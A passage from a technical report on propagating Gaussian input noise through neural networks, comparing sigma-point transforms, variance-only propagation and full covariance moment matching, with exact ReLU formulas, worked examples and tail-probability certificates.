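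Most current software uses a later version with three parameters, α, β and κ. It replaces κ in the formulas above with λ = α²(n + κ) − n, which puts the points at α√(n + κ) times the columns of L. When computing the covariance, it also adds 1 − α² + β to the central weight. Ko and Shafieezadeh set α = 1 and β = κ = 0. The central point then has no weight, which leaves a 2n-point rule known as spherical cubature. An entry in a 2026 estimation contest, covered in a later section, is also based on this rule.

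A common default is α = 0.001, β = 2 and κ = 0. In the running example this puts the points at 0.999, 1 and 1.001, all on the same linear piece, so the result is the same as linearisation. The estimates are much worse when the kink falls among the points. With a mean input of 0, the outputs are 0, 0.001 and 0.001, and their weights in the mean are −999,999, 500,000 and 500,000. The estimated mean is 1,000 and the estimated variance 2,000,000, where the true values are 0.798 and 0.363. The rule in effect estimates a second derivative by dividing a small difference by the square of a tiny step, and at a kink this quotient becomes very large. In Kuang and Lin's tests on random networks with large input variance, the median KL divergence for this version was about 2,000 times that of moment matching, compared with 33 times for the version with κ alone.

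### Through the whole network or one neuron at a time

Running every sigma point through the whole network keeps track of all the dependence between neurons, because each run is an ordinary forward pass, but it requires 2n + 1 passes. The alternative is to apply a one-dimensional transform inside each layer. The mean and standard deviation of each pre-activation determine three points, which give the mean and variance after the nonlinearity. This takes only three evaluations of a scalar function per neuron, but it loses the covariances between neurons.

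In the running example, the three-point rule gives the two hidden neurons variances of 0.652 and 0.074, which add to 0.726 if the neurons are treated as independent. Their covariance under the same points is −0.137, and adding twice that gives 0.452, the variance from the whole-network version. Without the covariance, the Gaussian tail estimate is 0.0197, which is closer to the true value only because two errors happen to offset each other.

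An early test came from speech recognition, where a recogniser often works on sound that another program has denoised, so the cleaned features are uncertain. Astudillo and Neto (2011), in *Propagation of uncertainty through multilayer perceptrons for robust automatic speech recognition*, carried this uncertainty through a network one neuron at a time. Abdelaziz, Watanabe and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty Propagation through Deep Neural Networks*, compared that approach with runs of the whole network. Their network had 440 inputs and seven hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, and it was used to recognise sentences read aloud, with a 5,000-word vocabulary, against household noise. Using 10,000 random samples as a reference, they found that the neuron-by-neuron variances were already far too small at the second hidden layer. The neuron-by-neuron method drops the covariances between neurons,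 which were individually small but number about two million in a weighted sum of 2,048 terms.

A full transform of the input would have taken 881 runs for each feature vector. Abdelaziz and colleagues used three: the mean, and the mean with all 440 features shifted up together or down together. This is not strictly the unscented transform, because the three points represent features that vary in perfect unison, while the noise was assumed to be independent across features. It still reduced errors slightly. The ordinary recogniser got 21.67 per cent of the test words wrong, compared with 21.78 per cent for the neuron-by-neuron transform, 21.35 for the three whole-network runs and 21.27 for 50 random samples. Averaging the output probabilities instead of the final pre-activations lowered the error to 21.23 per cent for the three runs and 21.06 for the random samples. These differences are small,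 and because the recogniser used only the mean output, the experiment does not test the output variances.

*Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities* (Schodt, 2024) returned to the neuron-by-neuron version. The input is fixed and the network's weights are random, but the step through each nonlinearity is the same as in our example, with κ = 2 and the same three sigma-point weights. On a one-dimensional regression task with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, propagation with random samples needed about 128 samples per nonlinearity to match the three sigma points, and took about ten times as long. Exact formulas for the nonlinearity did equally well with a similar amount of computation, so sigma points are useful mainly where no formula exists. In the second task, a network located a simulated fluorescent molecule in an 8 by 8 pixel image. Its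 output layer used an unusual function, with no such formula, that builds in prior knowledge of the molecule's position. The variances from three sigma points followed the theoretical limit on precision more closely than those from ten random samples.

In both comparisons, the networks were trained with the sigma-point approximation. As Kuang and Lin point out for methods of this kind, training can adjust the weights to compensate for a systematic error in the propagation, so good predictions do not show that the moments are accurate. The weights of a network trained without sigma points have not been adjusted to compensate for this error.

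### Images and other large inputs

A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit takes 1,569 runs, which is feasible. The 224 by 224 colour image from the first section takes 301,057. The same number of random samples would estimate the mean output to within 0.2 per cent of the output's standard deviation, with no assumption about the network's shape.

The points also don't resemble real noisy inputs. With independent pixel noise and κ = 0, each one changes a single pixel by √n standard deviations, which is 28 for the digit. Real noise of the same total size changes every pixel slightly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the single pixel moves by 1.4, which puts it outside the scale. Choosing κ = 3 − n keeps the shift at √3 standard deviations, but it makes the central weight about −260, and a negative weight can produce a negative variance.

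A larger variant of the running example shows both problems. Let the output be |X₁| + … + |X₇₈₄|, with independent standard Gaussian inputs. Its true mean is 626 and its true variance is 285. With κ = 0, every point with nonzero weight gives an output of 28, so the estimated mean is 28 and the estimated variance is zero. With κ = 3 − n, the estimated mean is 453 and the estimated variance is −204,101. This network is an extreme case because every input is centred on a kink.

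One remedy is to find the few directions in which the output changes most. Ji, Ren and Law (2019), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, average the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ over random noisy inputs and compute its eigenvectors. The output varies strongly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue dominates, its eigenvector w spans a one-dimensional "active subspace", and for independent noise of standard deviation σ the three points μ and μ ± √3σw would replace the full set. Ji and colleagues instead fit a quadratic curve to the output along w and evaluate it on 50,000 random draws, which takes almost no compute.

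Ji and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with a convolutional network. One direction was enough for noise of 20 or 30 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and two were needed for noise of 50. At the lowest noise level, the means and standard deviations for 1,000 test images agreed well with direct sampling. They report about a hundredfold saving in computation relative to 50,000 network runs per image. Finding the subspace took 667 gradients per image, and a gradient takes more computation than an ordinary run, so there is little, if any, saving over 1,569 sigma points. The advantage comes at higher dimension, because the number of gradients in their recipe grows only with the logarithm of n. The colour image would need about 1,200.

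The network was also an easy case, because it used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and its output was close to linear over the range of the noise. A single gradient at the mean would probably have given nearly the same direction. On any network, the method discards the variance from all the other directions, so it would miss a failure along one of them.

### Filters with learned models

Sigma points are best suited to filtering, where the input is the state of a system with a few coordinates. In Ko and Shafieezadeh's filter the state has two to six coordinates, so the filter needs at most 13 points. Two small networks adjust the assumed noise levels and the weight given to each new measurement. Compared with a plain unscented filter, this reduced the root-mean-square error by 26.4 to 49.7 per cent on three simulated systems. On 11 recorded drone flights, the position error fell by 22.4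 per cent and the velocity error by 34.3 per cent. The improvement comes from the learned corrections. The sigma points pass through ordinary equations of motion, so these results are not evidence of how well sigma points work in networks.

*Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) reports a harder test, in which the sigma points do pass through a network. The network has sine activations and approximates the chaotic Lorenz system, advancing its three variables by one time unit, about a full cycle. Earlier filtering studies used steps of 0.01 or less, over which the system is nearly linear. The filter receives noisy measurements of only one variable. With the one-parameter transform, regions meant to contain the true state 95 per cent of the time did so in 50.5 per cent of predictions, and in 53.5 per cent of cases once the filter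 had used the current measurement. When it also used later measurements, coverage fell to 35.8 per cent. Coverage was at most about 6 per cent with linearisation and about 98 per cent with moment matching. The three-parameter transform became numerically unstable.

The way a filter uses the covariance may cause part of the trouble. In a second experiment, which observed a linear system through a strongly nonlinear network, Kuang and Lin added a step that recomputes the covariance around the corrected estimate. The one-parameter version's prediction coverage rose from 82.3 to 93.3 per cent, and its error fell from 6.56 to 1.68, close to the 1.38 of moment matching. Both test problems were deliberately difficult, and Kuang and Lin do not claim that unscented filters are unsuitable for the easier problems where engineers normally use them.

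### What happens between the points

Kuang and Lin also give an example in which the transform misses all of the output's variance. Let X be a standard Gaussian, let the sigma points be −a, 0 and a, and let the network compute Y = sin(πX/a). The sine is zero at all three points, so the method gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0. With a = √3, the true variance is 0.499.

The same thing can happen with ReLUs. Three of them can form a tent that rises from zero at x = 0 to a peak and returns to zero at x = √3. The output is again zero at every sigma point, so the estimated P(Y > 3) is zero. If the tent is tall enough, the true probability is close to 0.458, the chance that X falls between 0 and √3.

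Another choice of α, β or κ moves the points and would reveal this tent, but another tent can be built between the new points. The transform uses only 2n + 1 values of the network, and networks that agree on those values can have very different failure probabilities, so no parameter setting can turn the estimate into a bound. A bound needs information about the network between the points, such as a proven limit on how fast its output can change. Even then, the gaps are wide in high dimension, because a typical noisy digit lies about 28σ from the nearest sigma point.

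Random samples also leave gaps, but we can calculate the chance that they all miss a forbidden region of a given probability, so we can issue a certificate with a stated confidence. Sigma points are the same every time, so we can't calculate such a chance for them. Even if all 1,569 runs on a digit give acceptable outputs, they don't certify the network's output under the noise.

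## Propagating variances and dropping covariances

Running three sigma points through each neuron gives only approximate moments. For a ReLU with a Gaussian pre-activation, exact formulas give the output's moments from the pre-activation's mean and variance alone. Variance-only propagation, also called mean-field propagation, applies such formulas at every layer and sets all covariances between neurons to zero. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

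### The mean and variance after a ReLU

Let the pre-activation be U = m + sZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian. The ReLU is active when Z exceeds −m/s, so its mean is the integral of (m + sz)φ(z) from −m/s upwards. Over that range φ(z) integrates to Φ(m/s), and zφ(z) integrates to φ(m/s) because it is the derivative of −φ(z). This gives the mean that stochastic linearisation already used:

E[ReLU(U)] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s).

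The mean square is the integral of (m² + 2msz + s²z²)φ(z) over the same range. Only the last term is new, and integration by parts turns z²φ(z) into Φ(m/s) − (m/s)φ(m/s). Adding the three terms gives

E[ReLU(U)²] = (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s),

and subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance.

Both formulas appear in an appendix to Frey and Hinton (1998), *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, which does not address noisy inputs. Frey and Hinton trained networks that generate images from hidden causes, with separate Gaussian noise on every neuron. To learn from an image, they had to infer the hidden values that produced it, and approximated the distribution of those values by independent Gaussians. To compute the training objective, they then needed only the mean and variance of each neuron's output.

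### The layer recursion and its cost

Suppose the inputs to a layer have means μ_j and variances v_j. If they are uncorrelated, pre-activation i has

m_i = Σ_j A_ij μ_j + b_i, s_i² = Σ_j A_ij² v_j.

The means pass through the weights, and the variances pass through the squared weights, which gives the diagonal of AΣAᵀ when Σ is diagonal. The ReLU formulas then turn the resulting means m_i and variances s_i² into the means and variances for the next layer.

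Propagating only the variances takes two matrix-vector products per layer, or 2n² multiplications at width n, compared with 2n³ for the full covariance. At width 1,000, that is 2 million multiplications instead of 2 billion. Storage falls from n² numbers to n, so the variances for the 224 by 224 colour image from the first section take up 0.6 megabytes, compared with 91 gigabytes for the covariance matrix.

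In the running example, the two hidden neurons have means 1.083 and 0.083 and variances 0.751 and 0.068. All four numbers are exact, and so is the output mean of 1.167. But the recursion adds the two variances to get an output variance of 0.819, when the true value is 0.639. It overestimates because it drops the covariance between the two neurons, which is −0.090 and enters the output variance twice.

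A Gaussian with the reported moments gives P(Y > 3) = 0.0214, which is close to the true 0.0228 only by luck. The true distribution has a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian, so a Gaussian with the correct variance would give too low a probability, 0.0109. The inflated variance happens to make up for most of the difference.

### Networks that report their own uncertainty

In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, Gast and Roth (2018) turned the recursion into replacement layers for image networks. Each layer receives and returns a mean and a variance for each neuron instead of a single value, and the network needs no extra weights. They derived the method from assumed density filtering, which replaces a complicated distribution at every step with the closest member of a simple family. Here the family is independent Gaussians, and the closest member under the Kullback–Leibler divergence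 is the one with the same means and variances. For max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch, they repeatedly apply a known formula for the larger of two Gaussians.

Their rule for leaky ReLU writes the function as ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(−x), where c is the small slope, and includes the covariance between the two parts. Setting c to −1 turns the function into |x|, and their formula then gives the exact variance, 0.639, for the running example. Variance-only propagation therefore gets the right variance if |x| is a single activation function, but the wrong one if the network builds |x| from two ReLUs, because it then drops the covariance between them.

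Gast and Roth tested the layers on optical flow, which means estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. They set the input noise to a nominal standard deviation of 0.01 and trained the network to give high probability to the correct motion. On one version of the Sintel benchmark, the average error was 4.39 pixels with propagation and 4.58 for the ordinary network. The network with propagation processed 38 frames a second, compared with 106 for the ordinary network and 3 for a method that averaged 30 random runs. The average log likelihood, which is higher when the error bars are accurate, was −3.88 with propagation and −6.89 for a network that produced a variance only at its last layer.

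Propagation helped less for classification. On CIFAR-10 images, the network with propagation labelled 91.5 per cent correctly, and the one with only a probabilistic output layer labelled 91.9 per cent correctly. None of these scores measures how close the propagated variance is to the output's actual variance under the input noise. Training pushed the propagated variance towards the size of the network's errors, which is a different quantity, though useful in practice.

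### Shared inputs

Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so they are correlated even if the input noise is independent. In the simplest case, a network copies one input X into m hidden neurons and outputs their average. If X has mean 10 and variance 1, the ReLUs practically never switch off, so the output is effectively X, with variance 1. The recursion drops the covariances, so it adds only the m variance terms of (1/m)² and gives 1/m.

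With 100 copies, the reported standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1. The true probability of an output above 13 is 0.00135, but the method gives practically zero because it places 13 at 30 standard deviations above the mean. The means in the next layer are also wrong, because the mean after a ReLU depends on s. If the next neuron subtracts 10 and applies a ReLU, its true mean is 0.399, but the method gives 0.040.

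For an output with weights w_i on hidden neurons with covariances C_ij, the recursion omits

Σ_{i≠j} w_i w_j C_ij.

This sum is positive if neurons that rise together have weights of the same sign, as in the average, and the method then underestimates the variance. It is negative if those neurons have weights of opposite signs, or if neurons that move in opposite directions have weights of the same sign, as in the running example, and the method then overestimates the variance. If the variances of the m hidden neurons are correct, the true output variance is at most m times the computed one, and averaging identical copies reaches this limit. The overestimate has no such limit. For example, the difference between two copies is always zero, but the recursion gives it a variance of 2.

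Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018) published the same approach in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, shortly before Gast and Roth. They point out that, for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, two pre-activations are uncorrelated if their weight vectors are orthogonal. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the assumption of zero correlation is plausible before training, but there is no reason to expect it to hold afterward.

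They also compared the propagated moments with those from 1,000 random samples, which is the relevant test here. The table gives results for trained leaky ReLU networks at the last layer before the labels. The errors in the mean are averaged and given in units of the sampled standard deviation.

| Network and noise variance | Propagated / sampled standard deviation | Error in mean, variance-only | Error in mean, ordinary clean run |
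|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST digits), 0.0001 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| LeNet, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| LeNet, 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Nine-layer network (CIFAR-10), 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

On the small network, the means are very good. Their average error is 0.10 standard deviations. Matching that by sampling would take about 64 random runs, and the method takes about as much computation as two. On the deeper network, the reported standard deviation is a fourteenth of the true one, and the mean is less accurate than a single random run, which would typically be off by 0.8 standard deviations.

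Shekhovtsov and colleagues attribute the underestimated variance to the convolutional layers, where the recursion ignores correlations that are positive on average. These correlations arise because neighbouring neurons take input from overlapping patches of the image. The ratio of propagated to sampled standard deviation falls from 1.11 to 0.59 at the second convolution, but in later layers much of the drop occurs at the activations. This is probably because, once the propagated variance is too small, a neuron with a negative mean is treated as almost always off when the real noise would often switch it on.

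In the same study, the method performed much better when every layer added fresh noise. The ratio at the end of the nine-layer network was 0.69 with dropout, which switches neurons off at random, and 0.99 when each neuron was randomly on or off with a computed probability. Fresh noise is independent from neuron to neuron and masks the correlated noise from earlier layers. This report's problem is harder because the noise comes only from the input.

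The recursion can also overestimate the standard deviation. When Shekhovtsov and colleagues used it to predict how activations vary over a whole data set, its estimate at the last layer was 1.49 times too large for a randomly initialised LeNet with weights rescaled by batch normalisation.

### Pessimism in reinforcement learning

*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) uses the recursion to train controllers from recorded data alone. A learned model predicts a robot's next state as a Gaussian, and a second network, the critic, estimates the future reward from that state. The controller should avoid states whose value is uncertain, so the training target is the mean of the critic's output minus β times its standard deviation. An earlier method, MOBILE, estimates the uncertainty from ten random samples.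 Akgül and colleagues replace the samples with variance-only propagation, arguing that full covariances require too much computation for the benefit they bring.

On twelve simulated robot tasks, the final scores averaged 79.5, practically the same as MOBILE's 79.8. The average score during training was higher, 70.5 compared with 67.7, so the controllers learned faster. A plausible reason is that the target has no sampling noise.

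The standard deviations are more doubtful. In one demonstration, the propagated distribution of the critic's output has a similar mean to 10,000 samples but a much smaller variance. Akgül and colleagues present this as a sharper estimate. But the spread of those samples is the quantity the method is supposed to compute, and it doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. The smaller variance looks like the underestimate from the averaging example. Training can tolerate this to some extent, because a larger β makes up for a standard deviation that is too small by a constant factor.

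Their theory assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the actual error in the training target. They also measured how often this was true, which ranged from 16 to 74 per cent of the time across the twelve tasks and exceeded half on only four. On nine of the twelve, it was true more often than it was for either sampling-based rival.

### A bound that fails and one that holds

Akgül and colleagues also state a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the propagated and true output distributions, but the averaging network is a counterexample. If the bound held, it would be a certificate for any ReLU network. With X at mean 10 and variance 1, every term in the bound is practically zero, but the distance between the true distribution N(10, 1) and the propagated N(10, 1/m) is 0.80(1 − 1/√m), or 0.72 for 100 copies. The proof bounds the error for a single neuron and then applies the result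 to a whole layer, even though two distributions over a layer can match on every neuron and still differ in how the neurons vary together.

A valid bound has to allow for the worst possible dependence. Let r_j be the root-mean-square distance between neuron j's noisy value and its value in the noise-free run. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, whatever the correlations, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Therefore

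r_i ≤ Σ_j |A_ij| r_j

at every layer, with no Gaussian assumption. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability that the output lies t or more from its noise-free value to r²/t².

This certificate takes little more computation than an ordinary run, but it is loose. In the running example, r is at most 2 and the noise-free output is 1, so the bound on P(Y > 3) is (2/2)² = 1, which is trivial. With an input standard deviation of 0.25, the bound is 0.0625, but the true probability is below 10⁻¹⁴. In a layer of 1,000 independent neurons, adding absolute values instead of squares can inflate the result 32-fold, and these factors multiply from layer to layer.

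### Between a diagonal and a full matrix

One way to keep part of the covariance matrix is to divide the neurons into small groups and keep the full covariance within each, which Frey and Hinton suggested but did not try. With groups of k neurons, a layer of n neurons needs nk numbers instead of n². In the running example, a single group holds both neurons, so no covariance is lost. In the averaging example, the reported variance rises only from 1/m to k/m. With 1,000 copies in groups of ten, it is 0.01, while the true variance is 1. Grouping therefore helps if the correlations are concentrated in small groups that can be identified beforehand, but hardly at all if one source of noise reaches the whole layer.

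A low-rank form suits that second case. It approximates the covariance as D + BBᵀ, where D is diagonal and each of the r columns of B describes a pattern in which all the neurons move together. An affine layer turns this into ADAᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ. The second term is exact and takes only r extra matrix-vector products. The first term is no longer diagonal, so one has to drop its off-diagonal entries or compress it again, which loses information at every layer.

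At a ReLU, a simple option is to multiply each row of B by the neuron's average slope Φ(m/s) and choose D so that every variance matches the exact formula. One column is enough to make the averaging example correct. In the running example, the slopes are 0.841 and 0.159, which gives a covariance of −0.133 and an output variance of 0.553. This variance is 0.086 too low, whereas variance-only propagation gave one that was 0.181 too high.

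In a single layer, any such scheme gets the variance of an output with weights w wrong by wᵀEw, where E is the difference between the true and the approximate covariance matrix. The size of this error is at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of E times the sum of the squared weights. The averaging example reaches this bound with blocks. But computing the bound requires the covariances that the scheme was meant to avoid, and the bound doesn't cover errors that pass through later ReLUs. Wright and colleagues attribute the habit of dropping covariances to the lack of an exact formula for them after a nonlinearity, and their own work provides one.

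## Matching the full covariance at every layer

Full moment matching propagates the mean vector and the whole covariance matrix through the network. After each layer, it replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The affine rule gives these moments after each affine layer, and the ReLU formulas from the previous section give each neuron's mean and variance after the nonlinearity. The method also needs the covariance between each pair of neurons after the nonlinearity, which variance-only propagation sets to zero.

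### A series in powers of the covariance

Let U₁ and U₂ be two jointly Gaussian pre-activations with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and covariance c. Both pass through the same nonlinearity h. Wright and colleagues use Fourier transforms to derive a series for the covariance of h(U₁) and h(U₂), but there is a shorter route. For Gaussians, a small increase in c changes the average of h(U₁)h(U₂) at a rate equal to the average of h′(U₁)h′(U₂). Repeating this k times gives the average of the product of the k-th derivatives. At c = 0 the two pre-activations are independent, so that average splits into two separate ones. Each is the k-th derivative, with respect to m, of the mean output M = E[h(U)]. A Taylor expansion around c = 0 then gives

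Cov(h(U₁), h(U₂)) = Σ_{k≥1} (cᵏ/k!) M₁⁽ᵏ⁾ M₂⁽ᵏ⁾.

ReLU has no derivative at its kink, but its mean output is a smooth function of m, so the series still works. It begins

cΦ(m₁/s₁)Φ(m₂/s₂) + c²φ(m₁/s₁)φ(m₂/s₂)/(2s₁s₂) + …

The first term is the covariance that stochastic linearisation gives. The whole series is the Hermite expansion from the linearisation section, applied to two neurons at once.

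In the running example c is −1. The table adds twice the truncated covariance to the exact variances of the two hidden neurons.

| Terms kept | Hidden covariance | Output variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (variance-only) | 0 | 0.819 |
| 1 | −0.133 | 0.553 |
| 2 | −0.104 | 0.611 |
| 4 | −0.094 | 0.631 |
| 8 | −0.091 | 0.637 |
| Exact | −0.090 | 0.639 |

Two terms remove most of the error, but the rest disappears slowly because the correlation ρ = c/(s₁s₂) is −1 here. Term k contains ρᵏ, so the terms shrink quickly if ρ is near 0. At ρ = ±1 they shrink only about as fast as k^(−5/2).

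Wright and colleagues measured the truncation error for two ReLUs with unit variances, ρ = 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.00037 with four. An approximation that Anqi Wu and others proposed in 2019 was off by up to 0.116. The four-term error can be much larger at stronger correlations. With both means at zero, it rises from 0.00003 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.005 at ρ = 1.

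Extra terms add little computation. With k terms, a layer of n neurons needs on the order of kn² operations for the nonlinearity, while the product AΣAᵀ takes about 2n³. Wright and colleagues give a formula for the coefficients at every k for ReLU, the step function (which outputs 0 or 1) and GELU, the smooth function xΦ(x). Kuang and Lin's objection that someone has to derive each coefficient by hand therefore applies to new activation functions but not to these three.

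They also tested whole networks, using 75,000 random samples for each of 200 random input distributions. On fully connected ReLU networks with random weights and 100 neurons per layer, the sampled output variance was on average 1.010 times the computed variance with four layers and 1.016 times with eight. On a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, the average ratio was between 1.001 and 1.009 for each of the ten outputs. The method therefore slightly understated the variance, but by much less than in the variance-only results of the previous section.

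### Exact formulas

The comparison method in those tests came from Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*. They had an exact covariance for ReLUs, but only for pre-activations with mean zero:

Cov = (s₁s₂/2π) [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π/2 + arcsin ρ) − 1].

If we treat the pre-activations of the running example as if they had mean zero, we get an output variance of 0.363 instead of 0.639. For deeper networks, Bibi and colleagues keep one ReLU layer and replace everything before and after it with affine maps. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) describes this step as requiring too much computation to use in training, because it would have to be repeated after every weight update.

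On the MNIST network, the sampled variances were 1.38 to 1.73 times those from this method. In *Network Moments*, Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020) found a smaller discrepancy on another digit classifier, an average relative difference of about 0.19, and attributed it partly to the zero-mean assumption. They also extended the exact second moment to Gaussian inputs with any mean.

Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, give the general formula for one hidden ReLU layer. Write a₁ = m₁/s₁ and a₂ = m₂/s₂. Let Φ₂ be the probability that two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ are at most a₁ and a₂ respectively, and let φ₂ be their joint density at that point. Then

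E[ReLU(U₁)ReLU(U₂)] = (m₁m₂ + ρs₁s₂)Φ₂ + m₂s₁φ(a₁)Φ(ω₂) + m₁s₂φ(a₂)Φ(ω₁) + s₁s₂(1 − ρ²)φ₂,

with ω₁ = (a₁ − ρa₂)/√(1 − ρ²) and ω₂ = (a₂ − ρa₁)/√(1 − ρ²). Subtracting the product of the two means leaves the covariance. Φ₂ is also the probability that both neurons are active.

In the running example, ρ = −1, which makes the denominators zero. As ρ approaches −1, the two middle terms cancel and the other two vanish, so the average product is 0, as it should be because one of the two neurons is always off. The covariance is therefore −1.083 × 0.083 = −0.090, and the output variance is exactly 0.639.

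Thompson and McCrory checked the formula on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries from two electrical measurements. Over 40 test batteries, the root-mean-square difference between the formula and random sampling fell in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, as it should if the formula is right. With a million samples, the difference was 0.00007 for the mean and 0.00001 for the variance.

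Kuang and Lin derive the same expression for ReLU and present closed-form covariances as new. That claim is doubtful for ReLU, since they mention a 1990 statistics paper by Bengt Muthén as another route to the result. Their more original contributions are the formula for GELU and the treatment of residual layers.

### Residual layers and other activations

A residual layer adds a linear bypass to the nonlinearity:

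g(x) = h(Ax + b) + Cx + d.

The output covariance now also depends on how each activation varies together with the bypass. Kuang and Lin therefore need three functions of jointly Gaussian U₁ and U₂:

- M is the mean of h(U₁).
- K is the covariance of h(U₁) and h(U₂).
- L is the covariance of h(U₁) and U₂.

The third is easy, because an identity due to Charles Stein gives L = Cov(U₁, U₂) E[h′(U₁)]. For ReLU, this is the covariance of U₁ and U₂ times Φ(m₁/s₁). Entry (i, j) of the layer's output covariance is then

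K_ij + L_ij + L_ji + (CΣCᵀ)_ij,

where L_ij pairs activation i with bypass coordinate j.

The running example can also be written as a residual layer with a single neuron, because |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. The neuron's variance is K = 3.004 and the bypass has variance 1. The covariance of 2X and −X is −2, so L = −2Φ(1) = −1.683. The output variance is therefore 3.004 − 3.365 + 1 = 0.639, as before. Without the two L terms, the result would be 4.004, more than six times the true variance.

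The same formulas work for leaky ReLU, which is a scaled ReLU plus a linear term. Carrying skipped values along as extra coordinates handles a bypass that skips several layers. Carrying the input along the same way also gives the covariance between input and output, which a Kalman filter needs to update its state estimate. Kuang and Lin used this in the Lorenz filter described earlier.

They derive M, K and L for five activations: ReLU, GELU, the step function, the sine and the probit sigmoid 2Φ(x) − 1. The probit case illustrates the method. Φ(U) is the probability that an independent standard Gaussian Z is at most U, so its average is the probability that Z − U is at most zero. Since Z − U is Gaussian with mean −m and variance 1 + s², this probability is Φ(m/√(1 + s²)). Similar arguments give the GELU formulas. The formulas for ReLU and the step function then follow by taking limits, because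 GELU(λx)/λ tends to ReLU and Φ(λx) tends to the step function as λ grows.

The moments of the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) under Gaussian input have no known closed form and still need an approximation. Softmax isn't covered either, because each of its outputs depends on all the inputs. This matters little at the end of a classifier, since the scores before the softmax already determine the chosen label. But current language models are built on attention layers, each of which contains a softmax, and Kuang and Lin call this case an open problem.

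### A certificate for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, so the mean and variance of the output can be computed exactly. These two moments are enough to prove a bound on the tail of the output distribution without assuming anything about its shape.

Let the output have mean m and variance v, and let t be the distance from m up to the forbidden threshold. For any u ≥ 0, the quantity (Y − m + u)² is at least (t + u)² whenever Y ≥ m + t. Its average is v + u². The probability of that event is therefore at most (v + u²)/(t + u)², and the best choice, u = v/t, gives Cantelli's inequality:

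P(Y ≥ m + t) ≤ v/(v + t²).

In the running example, t = 3 − 1.167 = 1.833, so the bound certifies that P(Y > 3) is at most 0.160. The true probability is 0.0228, about a seventh of the bound. We can't tighten the bound using only the mean and variance, because some distribution with the same mean and variance reaches 0.160 exactly.

The same calculation applies to any classifier with one hidden ReLU layer. The difference between the correct label's score and a wrong label's score is an affine function of the hidden neurons, so its mean and variance are also exact. But certifying an error probability of 1 per cent requires the mean difference to be about 10 standard deviations above zero, whereas 2.3 would be enough if the difference were Gaussian.

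Gaussian concentration gives a bound that falls much faster in the far tail. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the network, which is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If this constant is at most Λ and the input noise is independent with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, then

P(Y ≥ m + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2Λ²σ²)).

The function |x| never increases distances, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound on P(Y > 3) is 0.186. The exact constant is generally hard to compute for a large network, so the usual substitute is the product of the weight matrices' largest stretch factors. ReLUs can be left out of the product because they never increase distances. In the example, each of the two weight layers has a factor of √2, so the product is 2 and the bound rises to 0.66.

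| Threshold | True probability | Cantelli | Concentration, Λ = 1 | Concentration, Λ = 2 | Gaussian output assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0228 | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.66 | 0.0109 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.042 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.16 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.014 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0029 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Cantelli gives the smallest bound at a threshold of 3, but at 8 even the loose constant gives a smaller one. The last column is only an estimate. It uses a Gaussian with the exact mean and variance, but gives half the true probability at 3 and about a fortieth of it at 5. The three bound columns are certificates, provided the software also accounts for the small numerical error in evaluating Φ₂ and the other functions.

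The concentration bound still holds for deeper networks, but the exact mean is no longer available. We can replace it with an upper limit, because the mean output differs from the noise-free output by at most Λ times the average length of the noise vector. In the running example, this limit is 1.798 for Λ = 1, and the bound on P(Y > 3) weakens from 0.186 to 0.49. For Λ = 2, the bound on P(Y > 3) is 0.98, which is practically useless. In high dimension, the average noise length is about σ√n, so the limit is even looser.

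### A second nonlinearity

Suppose the running example has one more neuron, W = ReLU(Y − 3), which measures how far the output exceeds the limit. The Gaussian matched to its pre-activation has exactly the right mean (−1.833) and variance (0.639). Applying the ReLU formula to this Gaussian gives W a mean of 0.0030. The true mean is 0.0085, nearly three times as large, because W is nonzero only in the upper tail of Y, which is heavier than a Gaussian's.

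The loss of exactness also invalidates the certificate. Moment matching gives W a variance of 0.0015. With the matched moments, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0060 on P(W > 0.5), but the true probability is 0.0062. The bound fails because the moments are wrong, although the inequality is valid, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

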